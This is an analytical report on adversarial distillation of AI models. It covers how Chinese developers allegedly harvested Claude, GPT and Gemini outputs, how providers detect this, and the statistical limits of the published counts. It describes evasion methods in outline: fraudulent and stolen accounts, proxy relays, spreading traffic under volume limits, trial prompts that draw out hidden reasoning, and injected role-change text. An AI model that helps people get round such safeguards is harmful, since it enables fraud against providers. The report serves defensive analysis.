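# Measuring the extent of industrial-scale adversarial model distillation: the evidence and its limits

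## What adversarial distillation is, and what its "extent" could mean

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or more capable. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Helen Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Adversarial distillation is the same technique used at scale without the permission of the company that owns the teacher, usually through disguised access. That company, the provider (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main ones), sells access through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives its responses. A request and its response make up an exchange, the unit used in most published counts, although providers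 do not define it precisely. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stresses that nobody can steal a whole model this way, because the provider keeps the file of numbers that makes up the model and the student's developer still needs its own training operation.

The dispute began with R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs and soon began raising the practice in private, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to a US House committee says that on 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo on the subject and Google published its own report. On 23 February Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In April a White House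 memorandum accused mostly China-based actors, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In September Anthropic named a longer list of companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026).

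### From matching probabilities to training on text

Distillation predates chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks for image and speech recognition to reproduce the probabilities that a larger network gave to every possible answer. Much of the useful information is in the probabilities of the wrong answers. A network shown a picture of a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and training on that difference gives the small network information about how the larger one generalises.

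Numbers that small barely affect training, so the researchers first evened them out. A network computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer i and turns the scores into probabilities qᵢ with the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the "temperature", is normally 1. A higher T pulls the probabilities closer together. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at a high temperature and goes back to 1 once training is over. On a standard test of handwritten digits the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The small network made only 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened probabilities. In another run the researchers withheld every picture of a 3 from the student. After they adjusted a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

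A customer of Claude or ChatGPT cannot use the 2015 method. A language model works in tokens, units of text a little shorter on average than an English word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and emits one of them. The customer receives the emitted text, but providers do not expose the probabilities that the 2015 method needs, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In his view, what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data. A developer asks the stronger model for outputs, saves the text, and trains another model to predict it.

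Training on text instead of probabilities affects what can be measured. Hinton and colleagues found that softened probabilities carry much more information per example than bare answers do, so a student that sees only text should need more examples, and therefore more requests to the provider. Text can also be bought from third parties. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those users had made their requests for their own reasons, and nothing in the traffic at the time would have marked the requests as distillation.

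### Four uses of a teacher's output

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate good example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. Current models also write out step-by-step working before they answer. Providers often hide or summarise this working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, so that competitors cannot train on it.

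A teacher model can help at each stage. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides this help into synthetic data, reasoning traces, data cleaning and grading. The division matters for measurement because each use should leave evidence in a different place.

In the plainest case, synthetic data, the developer sends tasks to the teacher and trains the student on the answers. Anthropic says Xiaomi took recorded sessions between its customers and its MiMo models and ran them through Claude to produce training material for both SFT and RL. Since the teacher's wording goes straight into the student's training text, some of it may show up in the student's writing. Distillation is harder for the provider to detect from requests, because any single request looks like normal work. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt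 asking for expert data analysis, which looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Reasoning traces are also used as training text. In its largest case, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting traces from two Claude Opus models and turning them into supervised fine-tuning data for its Qwen models. Requests for traces are more conspicuous because they have to draw out something the provider is trying to withhold, and Anthropic has built detection specifically for them.

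In data cleaning, the developer already has the text and uses the teacher to remove duplicates, errors and weak examples. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones. The provider would see heavy traffic, but the student might train on very little text written by the teacher, so a test on the finished model could find no sign of distillation even after millions of exchanges.

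Grading leaves even fewer traces of the teacher in the student. The teacher judges the student's answers, and its verdicts become the reward in RL. CNAS points out that checking "1 + 2 = 3" takes little ability, whereas judging whether a whole codebase has been translated into another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable grader. A verdict can be a single score, so the student's training data need not contain any of the teacher's sentences. The teacher influences the student by determining which of the student's own attempts earn a reward. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader with scoring rubrics. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that these requests served a live RL run, because the access was so widely scattered, and guessed that they were part of a small experiment.

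RL also limits what a teacher can supply. Lambert explains that the student has to generate its own attempts, which use most of the compute in RL, and that another model's text cannot replace them. The teacher can still write the problems or mark the answers. It can also improve the student through SFT before RL begins. CNAS notes that a model with better SFT solves more RL problems, and so learns from harder ones.

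### What the word covers

Even the basic meaning of distillation varies between sources. *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026), a February Reuters report published by The Sunday Guardian, described it as having an older, stronger model evaluate a newer one's answers. That description covers only grading and omits training the newer model on the older one's text, which is what most researchers mean by the word.

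The parties differ mainly over the narrower term. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that copy one model's capabilities into another without the provider's permission. CNAS also requires scale and unauthorised access, but adds that the resulting model must be for a foreign adversary or for an entity under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction or direction. An American start-up that copied Claude through thousands of fake accounts would therefore meet Anthropic's definition but not CNAS's. Toner emphasises competition. Academics routinely distil commercial models, and the field largely accepts this so long as they aren't building a commercial rival. The Chinese companies' use broke the providers' terms of service because they were building commercial rivals.

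Lambert writes that using synthetic data from any model you don't own is arguably distillation, and that his own institute used the technique to build its open model Olmo 3. Terms of service have long forbidden training competing models on API outputs, but he knows of no action against any of the smaller developers who worried about the rule.

His outlet later signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that defends models anyone can download and run. The signatories describe distillation as a widely used technique and urge policymakers not to conflate it with misappropriation, though they accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real concern. OpenAI and Google both signed, five months after publishing complaints about distillation. A company can consistently defend the technique and object to fraud, but readers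 can therefore infer little from its use of the word about which conduct it has in mind. All sides have a stake in this argument. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells closed models and supports export controls on chips to China, while many of the signatories build on open models or host them.

Anthropic's figures for Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, show how much the definition of distillation affects the count. Over ten days in June 2026, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the system that Zhipu used to extract and tidy Claude's reasoning traces. Over the same ten days, it attributed a total of more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu, most of which went to cleaning material that Zhipu had already distilled. Counting only the extraction of reasoning gives the first number, while counting every use of Claude in preparing training data gives something much closer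 to the second, which is about four times as large. Anthropic's headline total for Zhipu, which covers a slightly longer period under the label "distillation attacks", evidently uses the broader definition. Either definition is defensible, but a comparison between two companies or two providers means little unless the same definition applies to both.

### Four quantities under one name

Suppose everyone settled on a definition. "How extensive is adversarial distillation?" would still be at least four questions.

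1. **How much material did the students' developers extract, in exchanges or tokens?** A provider can count exchanges on its own servers, and outsiders cannot check the count. Turning exchanges into tokens takes a further assumption about how long each one was.
2. **How many organisations and accounts took part?** This depends on attribution, the step of linking accounts to a particular organisation. Proxy services that resell access, known as transfer stations, make it difficult because they pool their customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts carrying Alibaba's requests had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.
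3. **What share of a student's training data came from the teacher?** The student's developer may know. The provider can see what left its servers and has no view of what the developer threw away, rewrote or never used.
4. **How much capability did the student gain?** Answering this means knowing how good the student would have been otherwise. CNAS describes the direct test, which is to train the same model twice under identical conditions, with the distilled data and without it. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and at full scale the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

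Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. A developer can use billions of tokens on cleaning and add almost none of the teacher's text to its training set. A large share of distilled text may not improve the student much, since Lambert reports that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. But he also thinks a quick round of distillation can give a very large boost in an area where the developer has no proper training pipeline of its own.

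Even so, volume regularly serves as a proxy for the other quantities. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. They are using evidence about the first quantity to make a claim about the third and fourth. To support that claim, the agencies would need to know how much other work those companies do, which they cannot learn from traffic on American servers.

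CNAS makes a similar comparison more carefully but still overstates the result. It takes Lambert's rough conversion of Anthropic's February count into 150 to 400 billion tokens and divides it equally among the three companies named. It then writes that each share exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the SFT data behind DeepSeek's R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. On those numbers, each share is only about 8 to 21 times as large. The traffic was also not evenly spread, and DeepSeek accounted for roughly one exchange in a hundred. At Lambert's assumed length, its portion comes to less than 4 billion tokens, which is smaller than the R1 data set. All of these figures count tokens requested, and how many were used in training is unknown.

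The same paper argues more convincingly that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if distillation did not benefit them. This is plausible, since companies seldom keep up a troublesome practice for months and get nothing for it, but it does not show how much they gain. According to the agencies' own advisory, the accused companies cut their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and the cheaper the access, the smaller the gain needed to justify it. CNAS and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, both concede that nobody can measure the gain precisely from outside. Toner drew a more limited conclusion from the February disclosures, that the scale of the effort suggests at least some benefit but distillation is unlikely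 to be the main reason Chinese developers keep pace.

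## How companies detect distillation in their own traffic

Nearly every published figure on adversarial distillation is based on a provider's server records. Anthropic, for example, receives the text of each request, along with the account that sent it, the internet address it came from and the time it arrived. A single record rarely identifies a distiller, so detection mostly means linking thousands of ordinary-looking requests to one another. CNAS sorts the clues into prompt signals (what the request asks for and what the model returns), identity signals (whose account it is), network signals (where the traffic comes from) and behavioural signals (how an account acts over time).

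### What the requests ask for

Prompt signals depend heavily on repetition. The data-analysis prompt, for example, looks harmless once but suspicious after tens of thousands of variations. In February Anthropic said its investigators look for enormous volume in a few subject areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that closely matches what a developer would want for training. DeepSeek's requests fitted this description. Besides the rubric grading, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a response that was already complete, and to produce politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which few customers outside China would have much use for.

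Campaigns that repeat the same text are easier to recognise. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning. Once investigators know such an instruction, they can find the other requests with little more than a text search. This may partly explain why Alibaba's count is so much larger than anyone else's, since a company that varied its wording would leave fewer requests that investigators could confidently attribute to it.

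Distillers vary their wording. One company, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than twelve thousand trial requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would draw out Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. A burst of trials like this is easy to notice, but the main campaign that follows uses techniques that have already got past the provider's defences.

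Legitimate customers also make most of these requests. A hospital evaluating Claude may ask it to show its reasoning, and a software company checking its own chatbot may ask Claude to grade thousands of replies against a rubric. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has good reason to present detection as workable. But in its *Issue Brief* (2026), it conceded that the common methods, including critiques, grading and synthetic data, all have benign uses, and that this makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

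Providers automate the search with classifiers, which sort requests into suspicious and ordinary ones. By October Anthropic had a two-stage classifier for attempts to retrieve hidden reasoning, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Because such attempts are more conspicuous than data cleaning or grading, a count based only on prompts would overrepresent reasoning extraction. Investigators can find the less conspicuous uses after linking the accounts by other means, which is presumably how Anthropic attributed so much data cleaning to Zhipu.

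### Accounts, addresses and timing

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers mostly reach it through transfer stations, which forward customers' requests to Claude and pass back the answers. Operators send these requests through accounts they open in bulk with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or through API keys stolen from real companies. They routinely lose accounts to bans, and CNAS found one large operator that lists bans among its ordinary expenses.

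A provider can check an account's email address, payment card, billing address and how long the account has existed. Fake accounts often have something in common. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used relied on disposable email addresses and virtual cards. Stolen keys are harder to catch this way because the identity behind them is genuine and belongs to the victim. A provider that relied on the name on the account would attribute the distiller's requests to an innocent company. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often, and it can now require a user it suspects to prove their identity.

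Network signals include the IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet), whether it belongs to a home or a business, and whether its location matches the account details. Using a Chinese address would break Anthropic's rules, but distillers seldom show one. Most of the accounts in one network that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and Alibaba's traffic came partly through home internet connections. CNAS considers it impractical to block the relays that carry such traffic, because the same infrastructure carries legitimate business traffic and the operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update the blocklists.

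The remaining signal is how an account behaves. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to monitor subscription-to-usage ratios (how heavily an account is used relative to what its owner pays), new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A typical subscriber uses only part of the allowance, and unevenly, while an account that serves a whole team or an automated program can exhaust it from the first day. An honest programmer who leaves several AI agents running overnight can also exhaust it, and many more programmers do this than a year ago.

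Distillers can also stay under any per-account volume limit by spreading requests across many accounts. By Anthropic's figures, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Xiaomi's campaign averaged roughly 13 requests per account per day. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. These are averages, and some accounts may have sent many more requests than others, but no sensible volume limit would catch an account that sends six requests a day.

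When individual accounts are that quiet, investigators have to check whether they act together. Anthropic saw synchronised traffic and identical patterns across DeepSeek's accounts, which it interpreted as load balancing, or spreading work across accounts so that none becomes a bottleneck. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also try a new model on its first day, so speed alone is weak evidence, but a simultaneous move by many apparently unconnected accounts is harder to explain unless someone controls them all.

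Accounts under common control may still serve different purposes, because a transfer station controls all its accounts whatever its customers do with them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an interactive report from a Washington think tank, cautions that a relay's presence does not prove that every customer behind it is distilling. One of the fraud cases in Anthropic's September report shows how other activity can resemble distillation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude, generating about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. It bought access through Chinese resellers, rotated through throwaway accounts and used a standard set of instructions for its characters. The traffic looks very much like distillation in its volume, repetition, identity and network, but the studio was deceiving lonely people, and Anthropic classed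 the case as a scam. A provider that judged by these patterns without reading the messages could easily have counted all 2.36 million as distillation.

### Linking accounts to a company

In February Anthropic said it had attributed the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns with high confidence. Its investigators compared IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, the technical information sent with a request other than its text. They traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. They attributed MiniMax's campaign using metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap. In some cases other companies told Anthropic they had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

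These methods differ in strength. A match with a named employee is unlikely to be a coincidence, but on its own it proves only that the employee, or somebody using their details, had access to Claude, which engineers everywhere use for everyday programming. To attribute a campaign of hundreds of accounts to the employee's company, investigators also need the links between the accounts, which Anthropic has described only in outline. A match with a company's roadmap is the weakest clue, because AI companies release models so often that almost any burst of traffic will come shortly before a release. Anthropic used it only as confirmation. Reports from other companies are stronger evidence if those companies reached the same conclusion independently than if they were searching for indicators that Anthropic had sent them. Anthropic has not named its partners or said which attributions they supported.

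The best evidence may be what distillers carelessly reveal in their own requests. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to help build the internal systems on which it develops models. Programming requests tend to include file names, comments and project names. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that MiniMax inserted text meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, behave as if it were a MiniMax product. Material like this could explain how Anthropic knows which versions of Qwen Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning, which it could not have learned from request counts. It could also explain the claim that Zhipu employees switched from Anthropic's Fable model to two others "expressly because" they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Traffic volumes do not show motives, so Anthropic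 presumably read something the employees wrote, though it has not said what.

Outsiders can see the names of the accused companies, the general types of evidence, the number of accounts in several campaigns and a handful of sample prompts, at least one of which is an approximation. They cannot check the IP addresses, metadata, staff matches, account lists or the rules Anthropic used to assign each exchange to a company. The September report gives more detail about other kinds of misuse. For the dating apps, Anthropic printed domain names, a network address and the identifiers of two mobile apps, all of which a security researcher could look up, but it printed no comparable list for any distillation campaign.

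Anthropic has some good reasons to withhold these details. Publishing the indicators would help distillers avoid them, and publishing staff profiles would expose individuals to accusations they could not easily answer. CNAS, which wants much more sharing among American companies, also advises the government against releasing details that adversaries could use as a guide. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but none of them has published a check of the counts. SCSP labels the figures it reproduces as allegations by providers that nobody has independently verified.

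### What classifier errors do to a count

Even an honest and careful provider can badly miscount the distillation in its traffic, because distillation is a small share of that traffic and classifiers make mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of distillation that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent traffic that it flags.

In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 1 billion exchanges, of which 1%, or 10 million, are distillation. Its classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

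- From the 10 million distillation exchanges it flags 90%, which is 9 million.
- From the 990 million innocent exchanges it flags 0.5%, which is 4.95 million.
- Altogether it flags 13.95 million, and 35% of those are innocent.

A provider that published the raw number would overstate distillation by almost 40%, with a classifier that is right about 99.5% of its innocent customers. If it knows both error rates, it can correct the figure. The share of all traffic that the classifier flags is made up of correct flags and mistaken ones:

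flag rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

where prevalence is the true share of distillation. Rearranging gives

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example this is (0.01395 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.01, which recovers the correct 10 million.

Now suppose the provider wrongly believes the FPR is 1%. The same 13.95 million flags then give (0.01395 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0044, or about 4.4 million exchanges. An error of half a percentage point has cut the estimate by more than half. If the provider instead assumes an FPR of 0.1%, the estimate is 14.4 million. The estimate is far less sensitive to the TPR. Assuming a TPR of 70% when the truth is 90% gives 12.9 million. Innocent exchanges outnumber distillation exchanges by 99 to 1, so a small error in the FPR changes the expected number of flags more than a large error in the TPR does.

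No provider appears to have published both rates for distillation. Anthropic has come closest. Radar Digital reported in October that Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its distillation classifiers below 0.1%. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for certain requests that it blocks, including suspected distillation, in categories where it measures the rate below that level. Wrongly charged customers have a reason to complain, which provides a modest outside check. In the invented example, an FPR of 0.1% would mean 990,000 innocent exchanges among 9.99 million flagged, or about 10%. If distillation made up only 0.1% of the traffic, more than half the flagged exchanges would be innocent even at that FPR. Without the TPR, readers also cannot tell how much distillation the classifier misses.

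Anthropic researchers have published both rates for a general misuse classifier. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. On the Fable 5 model, this method flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations, with a false positive rate of 1%. These rates don't directly measure how well it detects distillation, but a distillation classifier with the same rates would flag 17.7 million of the hypothetical billion exchanges, and 56% of those flagged would be innocent.

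The 78% is the share of conversations flagged by a stronger classifier that the new method also flagged, so it excludes harmful conversations that both missed. A true positive rate for distillation would probably have a similar weakness. To calculate one, a provider needs exchanges it knows are distillation, and it can only get these from campaigns it has already caught, which are likely the easier ones to catch.

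The same difficulty affects claims that defences are working. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's new measures have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own figures for the reasoning distillers extracted, which would fall whether distillers were getting less or had become better at hiding. Anthropic calls the evidence early and accepts that nobody has yet made a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the full set of protections.

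### Counting whole accounts

Providers can avoid many of these errors by judging groups of accounts instead of single exchanges. An innocent customer may send one prompt that resembles distillation but is unlikely to share a payment card, a schedule and a template with hundreds of others. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation before acting, so that it can deal with them together. However, a mistaken judgement then applies to all of an account's traffic.

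Transfer stations make such mistakes likely. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A single account can also carry mixed traffic. While investigating biological misuse, Anthropic found that one account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them was drafting a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

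Suppose a network like this carries 10 million exchanges, of which 4 million are distillation. A provider that counts every exchange through the accounts reports 10 million. A provider that uses the classifier from the earlier example flags 3.6 million of the distillation exchanges and 30,000 of the others, so it reports 3.63 million. The first total is almost three times the second. Anthropic doesn't explain in its reports which method it used for its totals, or whether it combined the two.

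After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Such a move can help investigators, because requests with the same wording that reappear elsewhere just after a ban probably come from the same customer. Traffic is harder to attribute when several companies use the same accounts, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did, because the provider has to divide it among them. If investigators assigned each shared account to the company that used it most, the total for the pool might be right but the totals for the individual companies wrong. Sorting individual requests would be more accurate, and Alibaba's fixed instruction would have made that easier than usual.

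### Who can see what

A provider can only count the requests it receives, and a large campaign may spread its requests across several companies. According to CNAS, these companies see different parts of the traffic.

| Who handles the request | What they can see | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, through its own API | All four classes of signal | Resellers supply false identities and locations; traffic to other companies is out of view |
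| Cloud host, such as AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure | All four classes, for the models it runs | Privacy promises limit what it can tell the provider |
| Commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | The customer's account and network address | It can forward requests under its own credentials and spread them over several hosts |
| Routing software on the distiller's own machines | Everything | The distiller is the only party that holds the records |
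| Transfer station | Prompts, identity and origin if it forwards requests; perhaps very little if it only resells account details | Its business depends on hiding its customers |

Cloud hosting is the largest gap in detection that American companies could close. When a customer uses Claude through AWS's Bedrock service, the request goes to AWS, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. AWS promises not to share customers' prompts or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Businesses with confidential data value that promise, but distillers also benefit from it. A cloud host could search the traffic itself, but CNAS points out that it has less to gain. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft earn money from running many companies' models, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and do not depend on any single provider staying ahead. The networks Anthropic described in February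 used cloud platforms as well as its own API, and the company has not said how much of the cloud traffic its counts include.

Distillers can also conceal their identity by using commercial routing services such as OpenRouter, which give software developers one connection to many companies' models. Customers have ordinary reasons to use these services, such as finding the cheapest model for a task or keeping a product running when one provider has an outage. To the provider, a distiller's request through OpenRouter looks like any other request from OpenRouter. The routing service has records linking the request to a customer, but it has no obligation to share them with the provider.

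A transfer station can disguise nearly everything except the prompt, because the model has to receive the request to respond. Signals in the prompt are therefore the hardest to remove, but privacy rules also protect them most strictly. In the biology section of its September report, Anthropic argues that identifying misuse requires at least rudimentary retention of customers' data. Restrictions on keeping or reading prompts therefore limit how much distillation a provider can count.

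Splitting the work between providers hides its purpose as well as its size. According to Anthropic, before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model, it gave cybersecurity problems to another American company's leading model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. The other company would have seen requests to solve security exercises, which students and professionals make all the time, and Anthropic would have seen requests to grade them. The purpose is much easier to recognize when both sets of requests are viewed together.

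American law makes it harder for companies to share data about suspicious traffic. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' communications. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights and property, but CNAS considers it unsettled whether that exception covers sharing across the industry. Competitors that exchange information also worry about antitrust law. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, which would let companies find matches without showing one another the text. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single word changes, so companies would need a version that tolerates small differences to catch templated prompts.

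### Transcripts collected elsewhere

Some distillation data never passes through an account that the distiller controls. The clearest case is the transcripts SenseTime bought. Third-party applications and routing services had recorded their users' conversations with Claude and sold them, so there was no distillation traffic for Anthropic's classifiers to detect at the time. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found out, but one obvious possibility is that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software. A company that wrote the software without Claude might have left no evidence for Anthropic to find.

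Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect users' exchanges for training. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the choice of models doesn't establish it, because a reseller in China would naturally sell models that its customers can't buy directly. Evidence that MiniMax saved the conversations and trained on them would be much stronger, but Anthropic has published none.

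According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and used saved exchanges in training. DeepSeek selected customers who were using certain programming tools. Because the prompts came from real work, they were varied and would have lacked most of the repetition that normally exposes a campaign. Both companies also ran separate systems to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which produces more distinctive requests, but a developer that wanted only the visible answers could skip this step.

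Anthropic's September report gives exchange counts for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, but not for SenseTime's purchases or MiniMax's proxy service. Anthropic could in principle count the requests that passed through a reseller it had identified, but it would need the reseller's sales records or the buyer's data to learn how many ended up in a training set.

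## The counts companies have published

Three providers have published figures on the distillation of their own models, and all the large numbers come from Anthropic's disclosures of February, June and September. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives one number for one campaign. On 30 September, OpenAI described a July campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, and Johnson (2026) reported the numbers in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI added a rough figure for the accounts it bans each week on 20 November, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

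Each daily average in the table is the number of exchanges divided by the number of days in the stated period, which is 92 days for "May to July".

| Published in 2026 | Source | Accused company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Google Threat Intelligence Group | None named | Over 100,000 prompts | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
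| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across all three companies | Not stated | Unknown |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds", within the 24,000 | Not stated | Unknown |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Within the 24,000 | Not stated | Unknown |
| June | Anthropic's letter, in AsiaOne | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
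| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | May to July | 1.64 million |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July | 250,000 |
| September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not stated | 14 days in July | 864,000 |
| September | Anthropic | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
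| September | Anthropic | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| 30 September | OpenAI, in Johnson | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" only | 16,000 prompts | 4,000, rising to 15,000 by 28 July | 24 and 25 July | 8,000 |
| 20 November | OpenAI, in 新智元 | Unspecified networks | Not stated | Thousands to tens of thousands banned per week | 2026, most heavily in summer | Unknown |

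Anthropic reported each total as "over" some number, so SCSP treats the totals as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if Anthropic attributed no innocent traffic to the accused companies.

The providers also counted different things. In the campaign Google reported, attackers tried to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, so the 100,000 prompts are attempts, many of which presumably failed. Anthropic doesn't say whether an exchange in which Claude withheld its reasoning still counts towards a company's total. This could affect the totals considerably, since most of the 12,000 trial requests that one unnamed company sent to Claude were unsuccessful.

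OpenAI's count is narrower still, covering two days and only prompts that fitted what OpenAI called a "relevant extraction pattern". Johnson reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and stopped it on 28 July. OpenAI links a core cluster to people working on Moonshot's behalf but doesn't give its size, and is unsure whether all the activity is related. Anthropic's daily average for Moonshot over the same summer is about thirty times as high. At least part of the gap probably comes from OpenAI counting one technique while Anthropic counted everything it attributed to Moonshot's campaign, though Moonshot may also have preferred Claude.

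The weekly ban counts measure extraction less directly, because a banned account may have sent one prompt or a million. OpenAI also removes whole networks at a time, according to 新智元, so a week with many bans may mean that investigators connected a large group of accounts that had been active for months.

### What OpenAI told Congress in February

OpenAI publicly released its memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. Anthropic's first counts came out eleven days later. In passages quoted by Reuters and published by The News, OpenAI said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions, using third-party routers that masked their source. It also said the employees had written code to automatically collect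 the outputs of US models for distillation. According to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences.

These passages contain no numbers. The figures that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the memo are about China's new electricity capacity, put at ten times what the US had added, and ChatGPT's growth of about 10% a month. Just Security's side-by-side summary of the February disclosures gives counts of exchanges and accounts for Anthropic but only methods for OpenAI. The memo apparently contains no count of exchanges or accounts, and no dates for the activity.

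Without counts, a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek's code ran a few thousand times or many millions. The memo is still useful evidence, because if OpenAI is right that DeepSeek employees wrote software to collect outputs for training, then DeepSeek's use was deliberate and organised. A large number of exchanges would not prove that by itself.

### Daily rates

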